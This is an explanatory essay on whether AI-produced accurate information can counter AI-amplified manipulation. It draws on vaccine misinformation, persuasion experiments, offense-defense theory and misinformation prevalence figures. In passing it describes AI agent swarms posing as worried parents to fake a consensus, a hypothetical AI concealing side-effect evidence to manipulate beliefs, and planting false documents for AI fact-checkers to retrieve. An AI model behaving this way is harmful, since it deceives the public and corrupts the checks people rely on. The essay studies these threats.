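# Can AI-amplified accurate information offset AI-amplified manipulation?

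## What the question asks

Generative AI, software that writes text or makes images and audio on request, has made persuasive material very cheap to produce. This helps both people who want to spread falsehoods and people who want to correct them, since a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can write an accurate leaflet as quickly as a misleading one. The question is whether the accurate material can cancel the effect of the misleading material. Researchers are studying this in a growing number of experiments, and it is also part of a much older argument about free speech.

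Vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV) prevents about 90% of the cancers associated with the virus, yet uptake among American adolescents has stayed at around 60% (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*). Suppose a group opposed to the vaccine uses a language model to write ten thousand posts, each under a different invented name, falsely claiming that the vaccine makes girls infertile. The national health agency notices and uses the same model to reply to each post, explaining the evidence on fertility in plain language.

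The case is made up, but both halves have real counterparts. In October, Sarwar (2026) reported in *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* on what researchers called the first documented large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation, in a dispute over disposable vapes. Health agencies are already exploring AI tools for talking to parents about vaccines, which is why Sehgal and colleagues ran their trial.

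### Misinformation, persuasion, manipulation, paltering

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention of the person who spreads it. A mother who believes the infertility claim and forwards it to her sister is spreading misinformation, even though she only means to help.

Persuasion changes people's minds by giving them reasons that they can inspect and reject. The agency persuades when it sends a parent the results of the fertility studies and a link to the data. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Simon (2026) makes much the same distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* and adds that people often confuse the two. The clearest example of manipulation in the vaccine case is the ten thousand invented names. A parent who scrolls past them concludes, without having been given an argument, that many other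 parents are worried.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most proposed definitions into three rough families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure that stops short of coercion. Each family leaves out some cases. For instance, nagging and guilt trips are neither hidden nor obviously deceptive, but people still call them manipulative. For mass-produced posts, trickery and bypassing reason matter more than pressure, because a stranger online has little power to punish readers who ignore him.

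Paltering is misleading people with statements that are each true. For example, someone who posts about ten girls who really did fall ill in the month after their vaccination is paltering if he knows that just as many unvaccinated girls fell ill that month and leaves it out. *Paltering* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2009) defines a lie as combining an intent to deceive, literally false words and a false impression in the listener. Paltering involves the intent and the impression but no false words. One of the two, a tournament bridge player, could truthfully mention reaching the finals of a world championship without adding that a tenth of the pairs get there. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reserves the word for the active use of true statements, so keeping quiet doesn't count. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that palters do more harm in total than lies, because a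 palterer who gets caught can say that the listener misunderstood, and because there are many ways to palter about a given fact but only a few ways to lie about it.

People can therefore spread a falsehood without manipulating anyone, as the mother does, or manipulate others using only true statements, as the palterer does. Manipulation can even support a true belief. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) considers an AI system that conceals evidence of side effects so that people will keep their justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. An agency that responds only to false statements will miss much of the manipulation, and it could also manipulate people itself.

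### Three meanings of "offset"

If the agency announced that it had offset the false posts, it could mean any of these:

- **Equal volume:** there are as many accurate messages in circulation as false ones.
- **Equal exposure:** people see the accurate messages as often as they see the false ones.
- **Equal effect on beliefs:** the accurate messages do at least as much to people's beliefs as the false ones, so that people end up no further from the truth.

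Ten thousand replies to ten thousand posts make the volume equal on the first day, even if the replies sit on the agency's own website and nobody reads them. If the platform places a reply directly under every post, each parent who sees the claim also sees the answer, so exposure is equal too. Suppose one of these parents rates how sure she is that the vaccine causes infertility, from 0 to 100, and starts at 20. The post raises her rating to 35. The reply lowers it only to 28, because she doubts the agency and only half believes the reply. Even with equal volume and exposure, she ends up 8 points further from the truth than if both sides had stayed silent.

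The numbers for that parent are invented, but Sehgal and colleagues found a similar gap between the amount of information and its effect. They randomly assigned 1,297 parents to read government leaflets on the HPV vaccine, to talk with one of two versions of a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, or to see nothing. The wordier chatbot produced about 820 words in a typical conversation, against 589 to 680 in the leaflets, and parents spent an average of 69 seconds longer with it. It didn't increase their intention to vaccinate any more than the leaflets did.

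Accurate information offsets manipulation when people's beliefs end up at least as accurate as they would have been without either. Let *t* be the accurate answer, *b₀* the belief a person would have held if neither message had reached her, and *b₁* her belief after both. Offsetting requires that |*b₁* − *t*| ≤ |*b₀* − *t*|. For the parent above, *t* is close to 0, *b₀* is 20 and *b₁* is 28, so the accurate information did not offset the manipulation. The requirement is modest, since a final belief of 20 would have met it and still been somewhat mistaken.

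The test also needs a value for *t*. The evidence supplies one for the infertility claim. Where experts disagree, Tarsney's definition of deception is useful. It

 counts a statement as deceptive if the statement tends to move a person away from the belief she would endorse after seeing all the relevant public information and having enough time to think about it. This means no official has to rule on what is true, but Tarsney estimates that testing a single AI model this way would take thousands of hours of human work.

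### How researchers measure a change of belief

Most experiments on AI persuasion use a 0-to-100 scale like the parent's and compare answers before and after a message or conversation. In one experiment from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot. Among participants whose chatbot had instructions to argue against the theory, average belief started at 55 and fell by 12.1 points. That is 22% of the starting level, or 1.06 standard deviations.

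A standard deviation measures how spread out a group's answers are, and researchers divide effects by it to compare studies that use different scales. But the spread depends on who is studied and how it is calculated, so an effect of 1.06 in one paper and 0.53 in another does not mean that the first message was twice as persuasive. Costello and colleagues selected undecided people, whose starting answers were close together, so one standard deviation was only about 11 points. The parents in the HPV trial varied far more in their starting intentions, with a standard deviation of 34 points, so a shift of 12.1 points would be about a third of a standard deviation. Sehgal and colleagues divide by the spread left over after allowing for each parent's starting answer, which is smaller and makes their effects look larger.

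Percentage points measure the share of people who believe or do something. If the share of parents who accept the infertility claim drops from 20% to 15%, that is a drop of 5 percentage points, or a quarter. A shift on the 0 to 100 scale may not change that share, since everyone could move from 80 to 70 and still believe the claim. In an experiment on political issues with more than 42,000 British participants, conversations with AI moved attitudes by about 10 points on this scale. Simon compares that shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it.

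How far to trust a figure also depends on how individual changes are distributed and on the comparison group. If half a group moves up by 15 points and the other half moves down by 15, the average change is zero, so it helps to have the whole distribution, which Costello and colleagues also report. Sehgal and colleagues compared their treated parents with parents who had seen nothing. Costello and colleagues had no such group and measured change from each person's own starting point, because earlier experiments of the same design had found almost no change in people who chatted about something unrelated.

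### More speech as the remedy

The hope that accurate information will win out is much older than AI. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that human judgement is worth relying on only because people can correct their errors, and that wrong opinions gradually give way to fact and argument. But he added that facts and arguments have no effect on a mind until somebody presents them to it. He also counted the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution among the "pleasant falsehoods", and thought truth's only advantage was that people tend to rediscover it over the ages.

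The American legal version comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, in a 1927 Supreme Court case about a woman convicted for helping to organise a branch of the Communist Party. Brandeis wrote that "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". This remedy applies only if there is time to expose the falsehood through discussion, as the text in the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California* shows. In an emergency, Brandeis would have allowed suppression. Tarsney worries about this condition because AI is improving so fast that deceptive speech could do serious harm before counter-speech catches up.

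Brandeis and Mill wrote about what governments may forbid. Someone could accept all their arguments about liberty and still doubt that more speech corrects false beliefs, which is a separate, empirical question.

### The argument in five premises

Applied to AI, the case for expecting accurate information to offset manipulation runs as follows:

1. **Cost.** AI makes accurate content cheaper by as much as it makes false content cheaper.
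2. **Reach.** The extra accurate content reaches people.
3. **Persuasive force.** Once people see it, accurate content persuades them at least as well as false content does.
4. **Trust.** People trust the sources that deserve it.
5. **Effect outside experiments.** What researchers measure in experiments also happens in ordinary life.

If all five hold, people's beliefs should end up no less accurate than if AI had amplified neither side.

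The premises must all hold, and a strong one does little to make up for a weak one. Suppose the false posts raise belief in the infertility claim by 5 points on average, and the agency's reply lowers it by 12 points in any parent who reads and trusts it. If one parent in five reads the reply and half of those trust the agency, the reply lowers belief by 1.2 points on average. Belief in the claim still rises by 3.8 points, even though the agency's message is much more persuasive.

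A failure on cost is probably the easiest to overcome. If the agency has to pay someone to check every reply while its opponents check nothing, it must outspend them to keep up. A rich agency can do that, up to a point that depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker. Producing text may not be the main expense, though. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. A model writes almost for free, yet the total falls by only a quarter to a half, so most of the money probably goes on getting people's attention.

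If the agency's replies don't reach the parents who doubt the vaccine, the agency matches the volume of false posts but achieves little else. This is Mill's condition again. Simon considers persuasion the "easy" part and attention the hard one, and expects the shortage of attention to limit AI persuasion whether it is used for good or ill. A shortage that limited both sides equally would not hurt the agency, but it would be a problem if the false posts travelled further than the replies, or if the replies mainly reached parents who never doubted the vaccine.

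Costello and colleagues set out reasonable arguments both for and against the idea that truth is more persuasive than falsehood. People can tell strong arguments from weak ones, and a true claim has more good evidence behind it, so an AI system that argues for the truth should be more persuasive. But listeners may respond to anything presented as a fact, and a persuader who is free to invent facts can always produce the most convincing one imaginable, or palter by selecting a true but misleading one. If falsehood does persuade better, then equal exposure to true and false messages leaves people worse off, and showing every parent both messages will not solve the agency's problem.

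The trust premise fails if parents trust the invented mothers over the agency, because better replies then won't persuade them. It also fails if parents come to distrust everyone. Their beliefs would then stay the same, which technically counts as offsetting, but they wouldn't believe anything new from the agency either. The premise also assumes that some source deserves the trust. In the vaccine case that source is the agency, but only because the example was built that way, and official sources can be inaccurate. In September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". Its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, who had said the same day that AI could "free us from medical tyranny". The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's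 AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked it 37 questions and got some right answers and some wrong ones.

Finally, the effects may not survive outside experiments, where nobody pays people to pay attention. Sehgal and colleagues required parents to spend at least three minutes with the material. Immediately afterwards, the leaflets had raised the intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations and the two chatbots by 0.48 and 0.33, compared with parents who saw nothing. After 45 days, only the leaflets still had a detectable effect, of 0.17, and no group reported more vaccinations. The researchers caution that 45 days is short for arranging a vaccination and that they recruited fewer parents than planned, so they could have missed a small effect. If the effects of false posts fade as quickly as those of corrections, manipulation is less dangerous than experiments suggest and there is less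 to offset. The argument is in serious trouble only if corrections lose more of their effect than false claims do, for example because a parent reads the correction once and sees the false claim every day.

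## Does cheap AI help attackers or defenders more?

If a group can write and post a false claim for $100 and the health agency has to spend $1,000 to undo the damage, the agency loses whenever the two have equal budgets. AI lowers both costs, by the same proportion under the premise on cost. Military theorists, who have studied this kind of contest for decades, have found that even if the ratio of costs stays the same, the advantage can shift when both sides can do more of everything.

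### The offense-defense balance

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with starting offense-defense theory in 1978. Jervis was concerned with the causes of war. When attacking is easier than defending, states have more to fear from their neighbours and more reason to strike first. Later writers often express the balance as a cost ratio. If an invader needs $3 million of forces to beat a neighbour who has spent $1 million on defence, the ratio is 3 to 1. A rule of thumb for land war also puts the defender's advantage at about 3 to 1. Many people believe attackers have the advantage in cyberattacks, but Lohn finds no consensus.

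*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the ratio of spending an attacker needs to beat a defender often changes as both sides spend more. If $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, $6 million may not be just enough to beat $2 million. Suppose a state builds a wall along half its border. An invader can go around the end, so the wall achieves little. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the invader is much worse off, although the ratio of spending hasn't changed. The paper's real example is France's Maginot Line, a string of forts that stopped short of the Belgian border partly because of cost.

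Their model of software attacks shows the same thing in numbers. Say a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them, and the defender, searching independently, finds and repairs *D*. On average, the attacker is left with *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N* zero-days, which are flaws the attacker knows about and the people who maintain the software don't. If the system has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 zero-days on average. If each side finds five, the figure rises to 2.5. At eight each it falls to 1.6, and at ten each to zero. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two tend to find different flaws, and later helps the defender, because few flaws are left that only the attacker has found.

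Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a better search tool as equivalent to more effort, so by this model AI would help attackers first and defenders later. They give four conditions that together produce the pattern:

- An attacker gains almost nothing at a point that the defender fully covers.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, there are gaps for the attacker to exploit.
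- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

### Can anyone cover every claim?

Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote about armies, software, missiles and drones, and false claims differ from all of these. A border has a finite length and a program has a finite number of flaws, but there is no limit to the number of false claims a person can make about a vaccine. If there are a million possible claims and each side thinks of a thousand, the software formula leaves the attacker with 999 that the agency didn't anticipate. Both sides could work a hundred times harder and still be in the early stage, where more effort favours the attacker.

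Something like this is already happening in child protection. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) draws on workshops with 43 experts in trust and safety, the work of protecting people from harmful activity online. Platforms find known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints against a shared list. That worked while the same few hundred thousand images kept circulating, but a generator can keep producing new images that don't match the list.

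False claims are easier to cover than images in one respect, because many posts can make the same claim. The ten thousand invented mothers all say that the HPV vaccine causes infertility, and the agency can answer all of them with one good review of the fertility studies. It therefore has to cover families of claims, and a given vaccine may have only a few dozen. The agency can also try to guess them in advance. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender does better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. An agency that asks a popular language model for the most persuasive falsehoods about its vaccine will probably get many of the same ones its opponents get.

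This works less well for invented events. If someone falsely posts that a girl at a particular school collapsed after her injection, a review of the literature can't show that it didn't happen, and the attacker can make up a similar story about another school the next day. Answers also don't last the way software repairs do, because a new group of parents faces the decision every year.

The agency can also wait and answer claims as they appear. It then doesn't have to guess, and is more like a warship shooting at missiles already in the air. Garfinkel and Dafoe model this defense with *A* missiles and *D* interceptors, divided equally among the missiles. Each interceptor has a probability *P* of hitting its missile, and each surviving missile has a probability *Q* of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits on the ship is *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

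The same calculation works for manipulation if claims are treated as missiles and replies as interceptors. If each reply independently has a 95% chance of working, and a claim does harm unless a reply to it works, then 50 claims with one reply each leave an average of 2.5 that do harm, while 5,000 claims leave 250. Two replies to each of the 5,000 claims would reduce that average to 12.5, and three would reduce it to below one. To do at least as well as it did against 50 claims, the agency therefore needs 15,000 replies, which is 300 times as many replies for 100 times as many claims. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fill the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way, and they expect growth in missile numbers to keep favouring the attacker. Replies also interfere with each other, because they compete for the same readers' attention.

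Answering every claim would still not be enough if the answers were weak. The condition that an attacker gains almost nothing at a fully covered point is reasonable for a repaired flaw, but it failed for the parent in the infertility example because the reply undid only about half of the post's effect on her.

### Making a claim and checking it

Generative AI makes convincing text, images and audio at almost no cost per item. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that this shifts the burden to whoever has to verify them. A propagandist can generate thousands of versions of a message, test which ones people respond to and discard the rest. Courts, newsrooms and election offices can't work that way, because they often rely on certain kinds of proof being expensive to fake. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) argues more bluntly that checking content becomes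 so much more expensive than making it that people have reason to discount digital evidence altogether.

Software maintainers have the clearest experience of how much easier it can be to attack than to defend. Many companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, and language models can write a plausible but false report in seconds. An expert may need hours or days to establish that the flaw doesn't exist, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). In a related trick, an attacker hides a new flaw inside a supposed repair. The paper cites an estimate that defending against this costs about a thousand times as much as attacking, with automated defences catching only around 62% of attempts.

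A ratio of a thousand to one is probably too pessimistic for most misinformation. A maintainer has to investigate each false report separately, whereas the agency can check the infertility claim once and reuse the result ten thousand times. The gap is therefore much smaller when a claim is repeated than when it is new. It also depends on how much of the checking people still do by hand. A model that can search the medical literature greatly reduces that work, at least where the evidence is already public.

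Other differences are harder to remove. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that exploiting a weakness takes less planning and coordination than defending everything, and gives disinformation made with deepfakes as an example. An attacker needs a widely available tool, while the response may involve a platform, a regulator and several newsrooms. Defenders also have to meet a higher standard. In its discussion of cyberattacks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a lack of standard quality checks makes it hard for defenders to adopt AI tools where reliability is essential, a problem that attackers don't have. The health agency is in a similar position because a single invented statistic in its replies would cause a scandal, while its opponents can keep publishing invented statistics.

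Defenders don't always lose, though. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) ran contests in which AI agents had to break into each other's systems while keeping their own running. Under a stricter measure, which counted a defence only if the service stayed available, attackers' and defenders' success rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Defending agents often found and fixed a weakness before the attackers could finish an attack with several stages, although a fifteen-minute contest may be too short for such attacks. The result also depends on the agents' ability to repair their own machines, which the agency lacks. Lohn's review lists nine arguments for a defender's advantage in cyberattacks, including that defenders can observe their own networks and control how they are set up, but a health agency can do neither on somebody else's platform.

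The experts whom Kelley and colleagues consulted expected attackers to pull ahead first and defenders to catch up later, much as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but their views differed by field. Specialists in scams thought AI would help both sides and preserve the existing uneasy balance. Specialists in elections thought attackers already had the advantage before generative AI, because some of them are governments with far more resources than their opponents, and expected AI to make only a modest difference. These are opinions from workshops that mostly Google researchers ran at Google offices between March 2024 and January 2025, when the models were much weaker. Still, attackers also gain first in a 2023 economic analysis by Sandrini and Somogyi. As Loth and colleagues summarise it, early generative AI draws news readers towards deceptive content, and the benefits come only once the technology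 passes certain thresholds.

### Is one success enough?

Kelley and colleagues write that in online safety, it has long been easier to create one attack that works than to protect against every possible attack. How much this matters depends on how much harm one successful attack can do.

Suppose an attacker releases 50 false claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being answered. The chance that all 50 are answered is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so there is about a 92% chance that at least one goes unanswered. On average, though, only 2.5 of the 50, or 5%, go unanswered.

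For a hoax that a bank has run out of cash, the 92% matters more. Depositors who believe the hoax will try to withdraw their money the same day, and so will some who don't, because they expect a queue. One version of the story that circulates unanswered for an afternoon can start a run, and answering the other 49 doesn't stop it. Brandeis's remedy of more speech also fails here, because it takes time to work.

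For opinions that change slowly, the 5% of claims left unanswered is the better guide, because no single post decides what parents think of a vaccine. Suppose each of the 50 claims would raise average belief by 0.1 points if nobody answered it, or 5 points in total. If the agency answers 95% of them and each answer fully cancels its claim's effect, belief rises by only 0.25 points. If each answer cancels only half the effect, belief rises by about 2.6 points, and nine-tenths of that rise comes from claims the agency did answer. The agency would therefore gain far more from improving its answers than from answering the last 5% of claims.

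The 8% figure also assumes that misses are independent. An agency whose monitoring system works perfectly on nineteen days out of twenty and fails completely on the twentieth also misses 5% on average, but it answers everything on 95% of days. Relying on a single AI model for every reply probably makes failures cluster like this, so that fewer days have any misses but on some days the agency answers nothing.

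### What the attacker wants

All of this assumes that the attacker wants people to believe something false, which an accurate statement can contradict. Attackers often want something else.

Some attackers want to create general doubt. RAND's *The Russian "firehose of falsehood" propaganda model* (2016) describes propaganda that is rapid, continuous and repetitive, comes through many channels, and shows no commitment to truth or consistency. If three channels give three incompatible explanations of a factory fire, an investigator can refute each one, but a viewer may still remember only that there were many stories and that nobody really knows what happened. RAND considers traditional counterpropaganda likely to be inadequate against this. Paul and Courtney (2016), in *Russian Propaganda Is Pervasive, and America Is Behind the Power Curve*, warned against countering the firehose "with a squirt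 gun of truth". AI could help people publish accurate information just as quickly and in similar volume, but more output from every side might deepen the doubt.

Other manipulators try to distract people. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, studied leaked emails between local offices and the propaganda department of one Chinese county. The emails yielded nearly 44,000 fabricated posts from 2013 and 2014, according to Harvard Magazine's *Fake social media posts aim to distract*. From these, the researchers estimated that about 448 million such posts appeared nationwide each year. Most of the posts praised China, the Communist Party's revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime, and avoided argument. Observers had long suspected the government of hiring as many as two million people to post under false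 names, but most had assumed that these people argued the government's side.

A fact-checker can do very little with a post praising a revolutionary hero, because everything in it may be true except the author's name. The post does harm by distracting readers from a protest they would otherwise have learned about, and the only remedy is to bring the protest back to their attention. The operation also shows that governments able to pay for the labour could flood a network before generative AI existed, so AI mainly extends that option to people who can't pay for it.

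The invented mothers in the vaccine case create a fake consensus. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect AI to make this tactic much more effective. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that coordinate without a human directing each step, join communities and imitate how people there behave. The personas don't need to make any false claims. Fifty accounts can each ask "I'm nervous about this one, is anyone else?" in different words. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues are warning about an emerging threat and don't regard the outcome as settled.

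Accurate information can partly counter a fake consensus. A representative survey showing that most parents are comfortable with the vaccine corrects the mistaken impression of what others think. But a parent may reasonably give more weight to fifty people in her own local group than to a national survey. Learning that the fifty accounts are fake would change her mind, but usually only the platform has the records to show it. Cheaper swarms also don't directly help an honest defender. The agency could easily create fifty fake mothers of its own, but it would then be manipulating parents, and its real advice would lose credibility if anyone found out.

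### When competing persuaders reveal the truth

Some economic theory is more hopeful. In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied when a person can learn the truth from people who all want something from her. In their model, these people can leave things out but can't lie, because she can check any evidence they show.

Suppose a car dealer has an inspection certificate that scores a car from 1 to 10. A buyer who knows the certificate exists assumes the worst if the dealer won't show it, so a dealer with a 10 shows it. A hidden certificate can then mean a 9 at best, so a dealer with a 9 shows it too. The same reasoning applies to every lower score except 1, where the dealer has nothing to gain from showing it. The buyer therefore learns the score from a single self-interested seller, without any competition.

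A less suspicious buyer needs help from a competitor. If a rival dealer would gain from her making a better-informed decision and can get the certificate, the rival will show it to her. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the informed parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, even an unsophisticated person can reach the decision she would make with all the facts. Roughly, this requires that whenever she is about to choose wrongly, someone with the missing evidence would prefer that she choose rightly. Competition alone isn't enough, because two dealers whose cars both rust will both keep quiet about it.

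This is a good answer to paltering. When someone posts only about the vaccinated girls who fell ill, the agency has the missing fact about unvaccinated girls and a reason to reveal it.

Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica returned to competing persuaders in 2017, this time letting them choose what evidence to produce, such as which trials to run. They found that competition can reduce the information people get as well as increase it. Competition is guaranteed to be at least as informative as collusion, regardless of the persuaders' interests, only if each persuader can bring about any possible outcome that is more informative, whatever the others do. An agency that can publish fertility data but can't access a platform's account records doesn't meet that condition. In both models the receiver takes in all the evidence the persuaders show her, so a flood of posts can't keep her from seeing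 a study.

How well these results apply to AI-written persuasion depends on three conditions:

- **Checkable evidence.** AI makes it faster to compare a claim with published studies or official records. But it also makes evidence easier to forge, and Ferrara describes reports of a rise in fake receipts convincing enough to defeat visual inspection. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, review attacks on the checking itself, in which someone plants false documents where an AI fact-checker will look for support. AI probably strengthens this condition for claims that a secure public record can settle, and weakens it for those that rest on a photograph, a recording or a stranger's paperwork.
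- **Sceptical receivers.** The car buyer has to know what the dealer wants and notice what he leaves out. Invented personas defeat this by hiding the interest behind the message, since few people wonder what a worried mother stands to gain. AI can help a reader who thinks to ask what is missing from a post. Disbelieving everything is no substitute, because the buyer who ignores the certificate learns nothing from it.
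- **Opposed interests.** Somebody must have a reason to correct the falsehood and the means to do so. Here cheap AI helps, because a small patients' group can now answer a rumour in six languages when no agency would have paid for it. But the opponent also has to see the claim. Ferrara points out that AI lets a campaign tell different stories to different small groups, so the people who could rebut a story may never come across it.

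The infertility claim mostly meets these conditions. Published studies address it, and the agency is eager to cite them. The claim that a girl collapsed at school on Tuesday is a harder case. No public record settles what happened, and if the girl exists, the doctor who knows why she fainted may not be allowed to say.

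## Does more accurate content reach people?

Published studies that counter the infertility claim help only parents who come across them or something based on them. AI lets the health agency publish far more of this material than before. The extra material has little to correct if parents see almost nothing false. If much of what they see is false, the agency has to win their attention from other sources.

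### How much of what people see is false

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, argued that misinformation is too rare for the fight against it to make much difference. In their simulation, 1,000 people come across news items over 1,000 time steps, and a few people see far more news than everyone else, as in real life. Each item has a 5% chance of being misinformation, defined broadly as news from sources known for regularly publishing fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan stories. On average, people accept 60% of the reliable items they see and 30% of the misinformation. The population's score is the number of reliable items accepted minus the number of misinformation items accepted, as a percentage of all items.

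In a hypothetical comparison, Acerbi and colleagues then found that raising acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 61% improved the score about as much as eliminating all belief in misinformation. They conclude that extra effort should go into getting people to accept reliable news. They would still keep the existing defences, which they think are part of the reason misinformation is rare.

This result depends on only 5% of news being false. If a fraction *p* of news is false, the score is 60 × (1 − *p*) − 30 × *p*. At 5% this is 57 − 1.5, or 55.5. Ending all belief in false news would raise the score by 1.5, and each one-point rise in acceptance of true news adds 0.95, so a rise of about 1.6 points would have the same effect. The simulation's answer of one point is a little low, but the conclusion is the same. In general, the equivalent rise is 30*p* / (1 − *p*) points, which is 7.5 points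 when 20% of news is false and 30 points when half of it is. A 30-point rise would mean people accepting 90% of the true news they see.

This calculation assumes that false items stay in people's feeds but are no longer believed. An agency that publishes more hopes to replace them with true items. Each replacement removes a 30% chance of accepting something false and adds a 60% chance of accepting something true, so it is worth three times as much as disbelief alone. To match that, acceptance of true items would have to rise by 4.7 points if false items make up 5% of the feed and by 22.5 points if they make up 20%. At 50%, it would have to rise by 90 points, which is impossible because acceptance starts at 60%.

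The acceptance rates are uncertain. *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information* (2022), an appendix by the same researchers, explains that the rates come from experiments whose organisers picked the headlines by hand, often avoiding ones that nearly everybody would believe or reject. One study avoided this by taking the most popular recent articles from low-quality sources and having people rate them within 72 hours. Its participants accepted 57% of true news and 37% of false news. Using the 37% rate for false news raises the 7.5 points to about 9, so the share of news that is false matters more than the exact rate at which people believe it.

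Most of the studies behind the 5% estimate counted visits or links to unreliable websites. They found that these made up 0.7% to 6% of online news in the United States, about 1% in Germany and 0.1% in the UK. Unreliable news is a much smaller share of everything people watch and read. In *Misinformation on Misinformation*, Altay, Berriche and Acerbi cite an estimate of 0.15% for Americans, for whom news of any kind makes up only 14% of the media diet. They also warn against being impressed by growth rates. Early in the pandemic, traffic rose by 70% for untrustworthy websites and 47% for trustworthy ones, but in March 2020 this amounted to 30 million extra views for untrustworthy websites and 2 billion for trustworthy ones.

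All of these figures are from before generative AI was widely available. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) provides newer ones. Professional fact-checkers rated posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain about health, climate change, migration, national politics and the war in Ukraine. A post's chance of entering the sample was proportional to its views, so the sample approximates what people see. The false share below is the number of false or misleading posts divided by the total number of false or misleading, credible and opinion posts. Science Feedback (2025) made the same measurement in spring 2025.

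| Platform | False share, spring 2025 | False share, October 2025 | False posts with AI-made images or video, October 2025 | Equivalent rise in acceptance of true news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20% | 25% | 24% | 10 points |
| Facebook | 13% | 15% | 7% | 5.3 points |
| YouTube | 8% | 12% | 19% | 4.2 points |
| X | 11% | 11% | 4% | 3.6 points |
| Instagram | 8% | 8% | 3% | 2.5 points |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 1% | none found | 0.3 points |

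The last column applies the formula above to the October shares and counts opinion posts as true news. On TikTok, ending belief in false posts would be equivalent to a rise of 10 points, many times the equivalent rise in the original simulation. The French part of the TikTok sample had an even higher false share, about 39%.

These shares aren't directly comparable with the older 5%. Science Feedback chose subjects with a high risk of misinformation, and half of its search terms were ambiguous or typical of misleading posts. It also left out sport, entertainment and most other things people use these platforms for. For news as a whole, the 5% case is probably still closer to the truth. For a parent who mostly learns about vaccines from TikTok, the 20% case is a better starting point, though it may be too optimistic. A third of the relevant TikTok posts were opinions that the fact-checkers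 could not rate either way. Of the posts that were clearly false or clearly credible, about 44% were false, which is close to the 50% case.

AI already adds noticeably to the share of posts that are false. About a quarter of TikTok's false posts contained AI-made images or video, which is about 6% of all the posts in the comparison. If those posts had been removed and not replaced, TikTok's false share would have been about 20% instead of 25%. One YouTube channel with 27,800 subscribers posts only videos of an AI-generated "Dr. Isabela Navarro", who appears with a white coat and fake diplomas and claims in one video that honey raises testosterone. Only 16.5% of the AI-made false posts carried a visible label.

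The fact-checkers judged images and video by eye and didn't try to identify AI-written text, so these percentages are probably too low. They also looked for AI only in posts they had already rated false, so their figures can't show whether AI has increased the credible content people see by a similar proportion.

### What the average hides

Exposure to false news is very uneven. In a French study that Altay and colleagues describe, 61% of participants didn't visit any unreliable sources in 30 days. In other studies, a small minority of people accounted for most of the false news read and shared.

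Suppose everyone reads the same amount of news, but one person in ten gets 41% of it from unreliable sources and everyone else gets 1%. The average is still 5%. For the nine in ten, ending belief in false news would improve their score only as much as a 0.3-point rise in acceptance of true news, so Acerbi and colleagues' advice is clearly right. For the remaining tenth, it would improve their score as much as a 21-point rise. A campaign that raises trust in reliable news by two points across the population would improve the overall score but do very little about the false claims this group believes. But Altay and colleagues point out that people mostly read misinformation they already agree with, so much of what this group reads may strengthen existing beliefs without changing anyone's mind.

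The score also weights every item equally, although some false claims do far more damage than others. A false tweet saying that Barack Obama had been injured in an explosion wiped out $130 billion in stock value. Acerbi and colleagues reply that any false item could have a true counterpart, so accepting the true one does as much good as accepting the false one does harm. This holds only if someone publishes the counterpart and the same person sees it in time, and the simulation models neither condition. The score doesn't test whether accurate information offsets manipulation, because that depends on what people believe about a particular claim. A parent who starts accepting more accurate reports about football transfers improves the score even if they still believe a false claim about the HPV vaccine.

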